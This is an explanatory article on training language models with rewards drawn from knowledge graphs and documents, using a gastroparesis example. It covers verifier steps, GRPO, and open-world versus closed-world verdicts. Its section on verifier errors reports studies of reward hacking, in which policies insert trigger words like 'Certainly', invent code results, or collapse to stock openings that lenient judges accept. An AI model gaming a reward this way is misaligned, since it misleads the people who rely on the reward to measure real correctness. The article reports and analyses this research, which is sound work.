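# Reinforcement learning for language models with rewards drawn from a knowledge source

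## Background: rewards, policies and knowledge sources

Reinforcement learning with knowledge-based rewards further trains a language model that can already write. The model produces an answer, and a program compares it with a source of knowledge, such as a database of medical facts, to compute a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The main attraction is lower cost, since specialised fields otherwise need expensive expert graders. Kansal and Jha (2026) argue in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* that a structured body of facts can grade even the intermediate steps of an argument without them.

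Take two facts about gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, write them as (diabetes mellitus, cause of, gastroparesis) and (metoclopramide, treats, gastroparesis). Suppose the source holds only these two facts, and a user asks which drug treats the stomach disorder that diabetes mellitus can cause. A model might answer:

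- "Metoclopramide. Diabetes mellitus can cause gastroparesis, and metoclopramide treats gastroparesis."
- "None. Diabetes mellitus does not cause gastroparesis."
- "Erythromycin. Diabetes mellitus can cause gastroparesis, and erythromycin treats gastroparesis."

The metoclopramide answer agrees with both facts, and the denial contradicts one of them. The claim about erythromycin is unsupported because the source has no entry on erythromycin. Doctors do prescribe erythromycin to speed up stomach emptying, so a reward that treats claims missing from the source as false would train the model not to give a correct answer. The verifier is the program or model that sorts claims into supported, contradicted and unsupported.

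### Graphs, ontologies and documents

A fact of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity) is called a triple. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges between them. Triples that connect end to end form a path, and each triple in the path is one hop. The question about diabetes takes two hops, from diabetes mellitus to gastroparesis and from gastroparesis to metoclopramide. The second hop runs against the direction of its edge, because the drug is the head entity of that triple. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on navigating graphs, handles this by adding an inverse for every edge.

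Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey, reports an influential set of criteria that requires a graph to cover various topical domains, which would exclude a graph about a single disease. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) quotes a looser definition, "a graph of data intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world". Work on rewards follows the looser definition. For example, Fonseka and Jha built one graph for gastroparesis and another for diabetes.

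The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a widely used medical source that organises concepts and relations from many biomedical vocabularies. Kansal and Jha take both their training questions and their rewards from a graph based on it. Older papers on graph reasoning also report results on a benchmark called UMLS, but it has only 135 entities and 5,216 facts, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a medical graph of realistic size.

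An ontology supplies the vocabulary of a domain and the rules for using it. *Knowledge Graphs and Machine Learning in biased C4I applications* (2021) defines it as a formal, explicit specification of concepts that a community shares, and notes that it may contain only the schema (classes, relations, restrictions) or both the schema and data. Usually, as in *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), the ontology defines the classes and the graph stores data about their instances. For example, "drug" and "disease" would be classes, and metoclopramide would be an instance of "drug".

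The rules matter for rewards because a list of positive facts rules out very little. Suppose the model wrote that gastroparesis causes diabetes mellitus. The two-triple graph lacks that triple, so on the graph alone the claim is unsupported. If the ontology adds a rule that *cause of* never holds in both directions between the same two conditions, the claim becomes a contradiction. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning* (2024) describes such checks for logical conflicts as one use of ontologies. So whether a system can penalise contradictions other than flat denials depends partly on how much its ontology rules out.

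A knowledge source can also be a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, journal articles or encyclopaedia entries. Documents can include details that triples leave out. A guideline can give the dose of metoclopramide and the patients who should avoid it, while the triple records only *treats*. Fonseka and Jha try to recover some of this context by attaching to each triple other triples from the same passage. If prose is used directly, however, the verifier has to interpret both the model's text and the source's. Graphs also involve interpretation. Fonseka and Jha extracted theirs automatically from biomedical text, and they warn that extraction mistakes (wrong relations, duplicates, missing links) carry over into whatever relies on the graph.

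### The objective and the learning algorithm

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt q, here a question, it assigns a probability to every possible output y, which usually consists of reasoning followed by a final answer. Models generate text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, but Kansal and Jha follow common practice and assign the reward to the whole output. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a knowledge-based reward depends on how the output compares with the knowledge source and may cover the reasoning as well.

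Training looks for the model weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(q, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the outputs that the policy π_θ produces for them. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, is the average of log(π_θ(y|q) / π_ref(y|q)) over the policy's own outputs. Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Both Princeton papers (Kansal and Jha; Fonseka and Jha) state the objective as expected reward alone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explicitly subtract the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

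If the reference model gave an output probability 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.8, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, sets β to 0.04, which would make the penalty for that output about 0.055. That is small compared with a reward of 1, but the penalty has no upper limit and grows as the policy drifts towards text that the reference model would almost never produce.

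*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm that both Princeton papers use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A raw reward is hard to learn from, because 0.5 is a good score on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. GRPO therefore compares the policy with itself. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and converts the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

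Suppose the policy answers the gastroparesis question four times, and the reward is 1 for a supported answer, 0 for an unsupported one and −1 for a contradicted one. Two outputs name metoclopramide, one names erythromycin, and one denies that diabetes causes the disorder. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. Each metoclopramide answer gets an advantage of +0.90, the erythromycin answer −0.30 and the denial −1.51. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, which makes the token more likely if positive and less likely if negative. The erythromycin answer becomes less likely even though its reward was zero, which suggests that a reward and its effect can differ in sign. If all four outputs had scored the same, every reward would equal the mean, and the policy would learn nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

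In practice the groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each of about 144,000 questions, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The paper also describes a version that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and the later ones, so a wrong third step does not count against a correct fourth step. This version could also be used to reward a chain of facts hop by hop, although a single score for the whole output is simpler.

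GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes its baseline from a second trained network, the value function, which for language models is typically about as large as the policy. PPO also normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss.

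Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before reinforcement learning. People, or a stronger model, write reference outputs, and training raises the probability of each reference token y_j given the prompt x and the earlier reference tokens y_<j, by minimising the sum of −log p(y_j | x, y_<j) over the reference. In the running example, SFT would pull the model towards the exact wording of one written answer about metoclopramide. The loss doesn't score the model's own answers, so it cannot penalise denying the link to diabetes more heavily than naming a drug the graph lacks, even though the first mistake is worse.

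Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores the language model's own attempts with a learned model of what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A reward model learned from pairs of ranked outputs to score the preferred one higher, and PPO trained the policy against those scores. When another AI model supplies the preferences, the method is called RLAIF. In either case, the metoclopramide answer scores well if the raters tended to prefer answers like it, whether or not anyone looked up the drug.

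### From walking through graphs to judging text

Early work on navigating knowledge graphs with reinforcement learning involved no language model. *DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) trained a small neural network to find chains of relations between two known entities, which could then be used to predict missing facts. Xiong and colleagues describe themselves as the first to use reinforcement learning to learn such paths, though Liang and colleagues (2016) had already applied it to reasoning over knowledge graphs, with a system that composes programs to answer questions. The *DeepPath* agent earned +1 for reaching the target and −1 for failing, plus a bonus for short paths and a deduction for paths too similar to those it had already found. If it picked a relation that the current entity did not have, it stayed where it was and received a negative reward. This is probably the closest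 early relative of a penalty for unsupported claims. MINERVA (Das and colleagues, 2017) took on a harder task. It received a query such as (Toronto, located in, ?) and had to walk to the answer without being told what it was. The reward was 1 for ending on the right entity and 0 otherwise.

Both designs use the graph to check whether an answer is right, but graphs are incomplete. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, pointed out that an agent can reach a correct answer and still receive no reward because the training graph lacks the relevant triple. If the metoclopramide triple were missing from the running example, an agent that arrived at metoclopramide would score the same as one that arrived at aspirin. Lin and colleagues kept the reward of 1 for recorded answers. For unrecorded ones, they used a plausibility estimate from a separate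 model trained beforehand on the graph's known facts.

They also described the opposite error, in which the agent reaches the right answer by an irrelevant path. In their example graph, a path runs from Obama to McCain over an "endorsed by" edge (a fictitious one, since McCain ran against Obama in 2008), on to the United States over a "live in" edge, and from there to Hawaii. The path ends at Obama's birthplace but is no evidence of where he was born. An agent that happens to find such a path early gets rewarded for it and keeps using it, so Lin and colleagues blocked random edges during training to make it try others. With both changes, the top-ranked answer was correct for 90.2% of queries on the small UMLS benchmark, against 72.8% for MINERVA. The plausibility model alone reached 93.2%, so on that benchmark the reason to walk the graph is to get a path that a person can inspect, not to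 improve accuracy. Ma, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, later improved both MINERVA and Lin's system by first training the agent on labels that mark every correct path.

*ReGen* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2021) then applied reinforcement learning to text generation. It fine-tuned a pretrained language model to turn triples into sentences and sentences into triples, first with a supervised loss and then with reinforcement learning. For sentences, the reward was a standard measure of overlap with a reference text, such as METEOR. Reinforcement learning raised METEOR only slightly on the main benchmark, from 0.418 to 0.425, and on the same benchmark it brought no improvement over supervised training in turning text into triples. The graph was the input for the sentences, but the reward did not use it, so a sentence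 could score well by resembling the reference while getting a fact wrong.

Around 2025, researchers began using knowledge graphs to score the output of general language models. Kansal and Jha cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who replaced human feedback with signals from a knowledge graph. Kansal and Jha trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a reward that depends partly on whether the reasoning mentions the entities on a reference path. Later in 2026, Fonseka and Jha used path-based rewards for their single-disease graphs. Checking is much harder when the policy is a language model. MINERVA could only follow edges in its graph, but a language model can write any sentence, so a verifier has to identify the sentence's claims and match them to entries in the source before anyone can assign a reward.

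## How an output is checked against a knowledge source

Suppose the policy answers the gastroparesis question with "Reglan. It treats gastroparesis, which DM can cause." Reglan is a brand name for metoclopramide and DM is short for diabetes mellitus, so the answer agrees with both triples in the example graph. Neither name appears in the graph, however, so a plain text search would miss the agreement. A verifier typically goes through five steps:

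1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own: "Reglan treats gastroparesis" and "DM can cause gastroparesis".
2. Link each name to an entity: "Reglan" to metoclopramide, "DM" to diabetes mellitus.
3. Map the wording to a relation: "can cause" to *cause of*.
4. Look up the resulting triple or, if the source consists of documents, retrieve a relevant passage.
5. Return a verdict for each claim. Both claims here are supported.

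A mistake in an early step usually survives to the end, because the later steps work only from its result.

### Where each step goes wrong

Language models usually split the answer into claims, and they do it well on general topics. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model missed only three claims. Medical text may be harder to split. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, cites a finding that FactScore, a well-known split-and-check method, produces many redundant, incomplete or invented claims in medicine.

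The size of the pieces also affects the verdict. If "Reglan treats gastroparesis and has no side effects" stays whole, a verifier may accept it because the first half is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern repeatedly among its misclassified claims. Splitting too finely can remove necessary context, for example by shrinking "metoclopramide is unsuitable for patients with a bowel obstruction" to "metoclopramide is unsuitable". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to repair this by judging each piece in light of the full claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a sensible test for such cases, counting missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict, as it would in this example.

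Negation is easy to lose because a triple has no slot for "not". A program that looks only for two entities and a relation between them will turn "diabetes mellitus does not cause gastroparesis" into (diabetes mellitus, cause of, gastroparesis). The graph contains that triple, so the verifier marks the denial as supported. To avoid this, the verifier has to record separately whether the sentence affirms or denies the triple.

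In medicine, linking seems to be the weakest step. If the linker doesn't recognise "Reglan", a correct claim about the drug comes back as unsupported. "DM" can also stand for dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, and a linker that wrongly picks this meaning will look up the wrong fact. *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026) gives "EGFR" and "Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor" as an example of two names for the same thing that share little text.

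Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, measured how well two standard tools link medical terms to UMLS. They hand-labelled all 219 links the tools returned for 40 answer options from ten exam questions. Only 46.7% of scispaCy's links and 35.6% of MetaMap's were correct. The others were either plainly wrong (about a third or more of each tool's links) or too generic to be informative. Still, MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, and scispaCy for 36. The main difficulty is therefore picking the right entity from the candidates, which usually include it.

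Short answers are especially hard to link because they give the linker little context. Zeng and colleagues inspected the released data of QA-GNN, an older system that reasons over graph paths between question and answer, and found no linked entity in 58.8% of answer options, compared with 3.3% of questions. When they ran MetaMap themselves, only about 1% of options remained unlinked, which means that much of the failure to link comes from the choice of tool and vocabulary.

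An alternative is to ask a large language model for the entity's code directly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. Letting the models choose from five retrieved candidates almost eliminated invented codes, but the models then found only about a quarter of the annotated concepts. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to re-annotate the test data, which they admit favours it on accuracy. The re-annotation doesn't affect the count of non-existent codes, since anyone can look a code up.

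How a claim's wording is mapped to a relation depends on how finely the graph distinguishes relations. According to Zeng and colleagues, UMLS stores 1,037 specific relation types from its source vocabularies and sorts every relation into one of 13 broad categories. If the verifier uses the specific types, it has to determine whether "relieves" means *treats*. With the broad categories, "metoclopramide treats gastroparesis" and "metoclopramide worsens gastroparesis" might both become *is related to*, and the second claim would pass even though it is false.

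When the source is a collection of documents, the verifier needs the right passage instead of the right triple. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a system that rewards factual reasoning, matches the entities in each question to Wikipedia article titles and keeps at most three articles per entity. Such a search might return an article on metoclopramide that discusses only nausea after chemotherapy. The claim about gastroparesis would then look unsupported even if another article in the collection confirmed it.

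### Why the verdict needs three values

When the lookup fails, a verifier that makes a closed-world assumption treats whatever the source does not contain or imply as false, while one that makes an open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *When Verification Fails* (2026) states the two assumptions as rules for judging a claim. Under the closed-world rule, the verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and under the open-world rule, it rejects a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it.

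The difference decides what happens to the answer "erythromycin", which is correct but missing from the graph. Take the earlier group of four outputs, of which two name metoclopramide, one names erythromycin and one denies that diabetes causes gastroparesis. If the verifier has only two verdicts, worth 1 and 0, the advantages depend on which assumption it follows:

| Output | Closed world, two verdicts | Open world, two verdicts | Three verdicts (1, 0, −1) |
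|---|---|---|---|
| Metoclopramide (each) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Erythromycin | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| Denial | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

The closed-world verifier discourages a true statement that is missing from the graph as strongly as a false one. The open-world verifier rewards erythromycin as much as metoclopramide, but it would give the same reward to a drug that the policy had made up, because the graph has no information about that drug either. A third verdict lets the designer choose a value between these extremes. Kartáč and colleagues use only two verdicts, and score a claim 0 if the cited excerpt either contradicts it or fails to support it. That works for checking whether citations support an answer, but as a training reward it would give erythromycin and the denial the same score.

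Neither assumption is right for every source. A hospital pharmacy's stock list is supposed to be complete, so a drug missing from it is not in stock. A graph extracted from a few thousand articles is not complete in this way. Some systems use a local closed-world assumption, which treats the source as complete only for certain relations or entities. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, the field's most persistent semantic problem is that people routinely read a missing path in a graph as evidence that a claim is false.

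Language models also confuse the two. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave models the same scenarios under open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules, using 960 test items. Some models answered "unknown" even though the prompt told them to treat missing information as false. A designer who uses a language model as a verifier therefore can't rely on the prompt to determine how it treats missing information, and should test it on claims known to be absent from the source.

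### How a source can contradict a claim

Since positive triples rule out little beyond flat denials, a source needs rules or explicit negative facts to contradict anything else.

One useful rule is that a relation can have only one value. Suppose the source applies this rule to *born in* and records that Obama was born in Hawaii. "Obama was born in Chicago" then conflicts with the source, provided the source also records that Hawaii and Chicago are different places. Without that extra fact, a program applying the rules would infer that they are the same place, because OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, does not assume that different names refer to different things. The rule can also reject a true claim, such as "Obama was born in Honolulu", because Honolulu and Hawaii are different entities. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) points out that a single-value rule makes every other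 value false for that one relation, while claims about other relations that are missing from the source remain unknown.

Two other rules concern classes. A domain rule gives the class of a relation's head entity, and a range rule gives the class of its tail entity. A disjointness rule states that two classes share no members. Suppose the ontology contains these statements:

- Gastroparesis is a motility disorder.
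- Every motility disorder is a disease.
- Anything that treats something is a therapy (a domain rule for *treats*).
- Nothing is both a disease and a therapy (a disjointness rule).

Now the verifier receives the triple (gastroparesis, treats, metoclopramide), in which the disease and the drug are swapped. The domain rule implies that gastroparesis is a therapy, while the first two statements imply that it is a disease. The disjointness rule forbids it from being both, so the triple contradicts the source, even though the source contains no explicit statement that gastroparesis does not treat metoclopramide. All four statements are necessary. Without the disjointness rule, a reasoner (a program that derives consequences from an ontology) would infer that gastroparesis is both a disease and a therapy, and would find no contradiction.

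However, a contradiction may come from an error in the policy's output, the mapping step or the ontology's rules. If the policy wrote "gastroparesis responds to metoclopramide" and the mapping step reversed the direction, the policy would get a penalty for a correct answer. If the rules allowed only drugs to treat something, and no procedure counted as a drug, the check would reject the true claim that some patients benefit from a procedure to widen the stomach's outlet.

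Explicit negative facts are simpler. A source might record that metoclopramide is contraindicated in bowel obstruction, along with a rule that a drug is never both contraindicated in and recommended for the same condition. An answer that recommends metoclopramide for a patient with an obstruction then contradicts the source directly. But somebody has to collect such facts, and there are far more false statements than true ones.

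*Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes how to automate the check. A model translates the answer into logical statements, and a reasoner such as HermiT tests whether the ontology stays consistent once they are added. If it doesn't, the reasoner can often list a minimal set of conflicting statements. The paper's method returns this explanation to the model as a prompt for a second attempt, but the same result could set a reward. The ontology must already be consistent, or every claim will appear to conflict with it. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses HermiT to check the ontology itself for errors, such as a rule implying that restaurants are a kind of city.

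Writing the rules takes a lot of work. A language model can draft them, but the drafts may be unreliable. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) cites research in which models did much better at arranging classes into a hierarchy than at writing domain, range and disjointness rules, which are the ones that produce contradictions. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) compared ontologies for UniProt, a protein database, including three that a language model wrote from the same summary of the data. Those three contained 73, 759 and 77 pairs of disjoint classes, so whether an output is penalized might depend on which draft is used.

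### Three kinds of verifier

The first kind of verifier is exact. It looks up triples, compares strings or runs a reasoner, and once the claim is in the right form, the verdict follows mechanically from the source. Most measurements of exact verifiers come from mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and concluded that these programs fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. They typically accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where wording varies more. Graph lookup probably has the same weakness, because entity linkers often miss names.

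An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim, and estimates whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These outputs correspond closely to the labels supported, contradicted and unsupported. Ren and colleagues use such a classifier to compare each claim in the model's reasoning with Wikipedia text, although their reward counts only the supported claims. A classifier can match paraphrases that a lookup would miss. It is also harder to fool than a model that writes out its verdict. Gupta and Joshi cover one study of mathematical verifiers in which simple tricks fooled verifiers that write out a verdict in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers were robust to them.

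The third kind is a language-model judge, which reads the claim and the evidence and writes a verdict. It can handle "Reglan" without a separate linker and can follow a long guideline with exceptions. Kartáč and colleagues found that even small judges gave scores that correlated highly with those of veterinary experts. But judges tend to accept too much. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey give these error rates:

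| Verifier and task | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model verifier, same mathematics set | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak language-model judge, medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The medical figures measure agreement with a panel of stronger models, not with doctors, so they don't include errors that the judge shares with the panel. The last row also shows that not every learned verifier is lenient.

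In another study from the survey, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, but larger judges were not reliably less prone to this error. Nine frontier models voting together provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes.

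A system could combine these types of check by looking up each claim in the graph first and passing only the failures to a judge. This would recover cases like "Reglan" with modest extra computation. In mathematics, such a two-stage verifier improved results by 2.3 points over rules alone but increased training time by 25.7%. The drawback is that the judge may accept false claims that the rules correctly rejected.

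### What verifier errors do to training

Suppose first that errors are random. An output is either correct (r = 1) or wrong (r = 0). The verifier accepts a wrong output with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability m, whatever the output looks like. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected reward is then

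E[reward | r] = a + (1 − a − m) · r

On average, a wrong output earns a reward of a, and a correct one earns 1 − m. Correct outputs therefore earn more as long as a + m is less than 1. For the language-model verifier in the table, a is 0.336 and m is 0.162, so correct outputs average 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336. The verifier's errors reduce the gap between the two averages from 1 to about 0.50.

This gap, 1 − a − m, is known as Youden's index and written J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what it does to GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy's output is wrong. In their simplified model, p changes over time at the rate

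dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. When J is above zero, wrong answers disappear over training, and noise only slows this down. When J is below zero, wrong answers replace correct ones, and when J is exactly zero, the rewards provide no learning signal. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, and accuracy did switch from rising to falling around J = 0.

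The claim that noise affects only speed holds only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the noisy objective is J · E[r] − β · KL plus a constant, which equals J · (E[r] − (β/J) · KL) plus the same constant. Halving the gap J therefore keeps the best policy closer to the reference model, just as doubling β would. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact amount. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lower final accuracy when training uses a KL penalty or a fixed budget.

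Tolerance for random errors varies a lot between models. One study in the survey flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from completely random rewards, even though they carry no information about which answers are correct. The explanation is still disputed, but these results mean that an improvement in one model is poor evidence that a verifier works.

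If a and m are known, Cai and colleagues correct for them by subtracting a from the reward and dividing the result by J, which restores the right average. They apply this correction after GRPO's normalisation within each group, which would otherwise cancel it. A second method needs only m, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected outputs. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from this method with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

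With three verdicts, the condition a + m < 1 is no longer enough. Suppose the verifier misses the negation in a fraction q of denials. Denying that diabetes causes gastroparesis then receives +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 2q − 1. If q is above one half, this exceeds the reward of 0 for naming erythromycin. A designer therefore needs to know how often the verifier mistakes each verdict for each of the others, not just its overall error rate.

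Real errors are rarely random. A linker that misses "Reglan" will miss it every time, and the policy can learn to avoid or exploit such regularities. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with decimal sums, where they could compute the true answer and add errors of their choice:

- A verifier that rejected correct answers in one common mathematical format only delayed learning. The policy dropped the format and went on to do about as well as with a perfect verifier.
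- A verifier that accepted answers close to the true value led to a plateau. By about step 50 it accepted nearly everything, so all the outputs in a group scored the same and learning stalled.
- A verifier that accepted any output containing "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the policy added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound.
- A verifier that accepted any output containing "python" destroyed the policy's ability to do the sums. The policy learned to write code and invent its result. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

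These outcomes depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much more reward it earned with the trigger than without it. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict them. Collapse could follow even when the verifier at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the policy went on to produce more and more of them.

In the running example, this suggests that failing to recognize "Reglan" is fairly harmless, since the policy can switch to "metoclopramide" and stay correct. Failing to detect negation is more worrying. On easy questions, a denial and a correct statement would both earn the full reward, so denials would continue but not necessarily become more common. On questions the policy usually gets wrong, the easiest way to earn a reward would be to mention any two connected entities, whether the sentence affirmed or denied the connection.

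Linking errors can depend on a claim's topic as well as its wording. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed on terms whose identifiers they had probably seen rarely. A policy trained with such a linker would receive less reward for true claims about rare conditions than for true claims about common ones, and might learn to avoid the rare ones.

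Naturally occurring errors have caused collapse too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge wrongly rewarded stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But policies don't exploit every flaw. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests missed some bugs, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. This fits Rad and colleagues' prediction for a verifier that is lenient but still better than chance. Nearly all of this research is on mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a model from the Qwen family, so applying it to knowledge graphs is still an extrapolation.

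### Errors in the source itself

Even a perfect verifier is limited to what the source contains. Doctors prescribed cisapride for gastroparesis until its manufacturer withdrew it from general sale in the United States in 2000 because it could cause dangerous heart rhythms. A graph built from older articles may still contain the triple (cisapride, treats, gastroparesis), and the verifier would then correctly mark a recommendation to use cisapride for gastroparesis as supported. Storing dates with the triples and updating the graph regularly would help.

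However, updating the knowledge source changes the verifier. Zeng and colleagues kept the same linker and changed only the UMLS release. The average number of concepts linked per exam question rose from 57.7 with the first 2020 release to 71.8 with the first 2021 release, and each later release they tried changed the links for at least 99.4% of questions. Yet 84% of the papers they reviewed don't state which release they used. If papers on rewards also omit the release, two groups could report results for "a UMLS reward" after training against quite different rewards.

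A fact can be missing from the graph because the underlying text never mentioned it or because the extraction overlooked it. *OMNIA* (2026), a system for completing graphs, uses the term "missing triple" for the second case, in which the text implies the triple and the graph already contains both entities and the relation, but not the triple itself. When a lookup fails, a verifier can search the original text. If the text doesn't support the claim either, the claim should stay marked as unsupported.

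Wrong triples are a particular concern when a language model builds the graph. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, built one from a single neuroscience textbook. They cut the book into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens and had Qwen3-14B extract triples from each, using a fixed list of 40 relation types. Two models from other families, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, then judged whether each triple was accurate in the context of the textbook. The graph kept only the 6,157 triples that both models approved and dropped the other 1,843 (23%).

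This protects less when the two models make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approved 20% of false triples, both would approve 4% if their errors were independent and 20% if they always erred together. The evidence that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes suggests that the real figure is well above 4%. Requiring agreement also removes more true triples than either model would alone. Under an open-world assumption, the policy then loses some reward for correct claims, while under a closed-world assumption those claims are counted as errors.

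The filter probably matters even more for the rest of the graph. Stephen and Jha next used GraphMERT, a small model trained on the extracted triples, to propose relations that the textbook does not state explicitly. Proposals that passed the same two-model check make up more than two thirds of the final 19,755 triples. When the book only implies a relation, the judges presumably rely more on what they learned in training. A reward based on such a triple then depends partly on the two models' judgments, even though the verifier looks it up like any other triple.

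A false triple also does more damage than random noise, because the verifier returns the same wrong verdict every time the claim comes up. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in mathematics, where the wrong reference answers were a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help, even when it used the true error rates. Only rechecking the references helped. For a graph, this means rechecking the triples, as Fonseka and Jha do when they remove noisy ones before reinforcement learning.

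## Rewards from closeness in the graph, and reward models trained on graph data

A graph's edges show how closely an answer is connected to a question, so the graph can supply a reward without any claim being judged true or false. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this for medical diagnosis in *RLKGF*. The patient lists symptoms, the policy names a disease, and the reward is higher the more strongly the graph links that disease to those symptoms. Computing the reward doesn't require known correct diagnoses or rankings of answers.

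### How RLKGF scores a diagnosis

The graph has only one type of triple, (disease, causes, symptom). For each patient, the system builds a subgraph from the reported symptoms, every disease that causes at least one of them, and the other symptoms of those diseases. It scores each disease in the subgraph in two ways.

One score comes from a random walk with restart. Imagine a walker who starts at one of the patient's symptoms. At each step, the walker follows a random edge with probability c or jumps back to the starting symptom with probability 1 − c. The more often the walker visits a disease in the long run, the closer that disease is to the symptom. To find these long-run probabilities, the system repeats the update

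w′ = c · Ãw + (1 − c) · e

until w stops changing. Here w holds one probability per node, and e is 1 for the starting symptom and 0 for every other node. Ã is the table of edges with each column scaled to sum to 1, so a walker at a node with two edges takes each of them half the time. Yan and colleagues set c to 0.7.

The system does this for every reported symptom. It then converts the results into one walk score per disease, R_p, using a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive values that sum to 1. Yan and colleagues don't specify how they combine the results for different symptoms.

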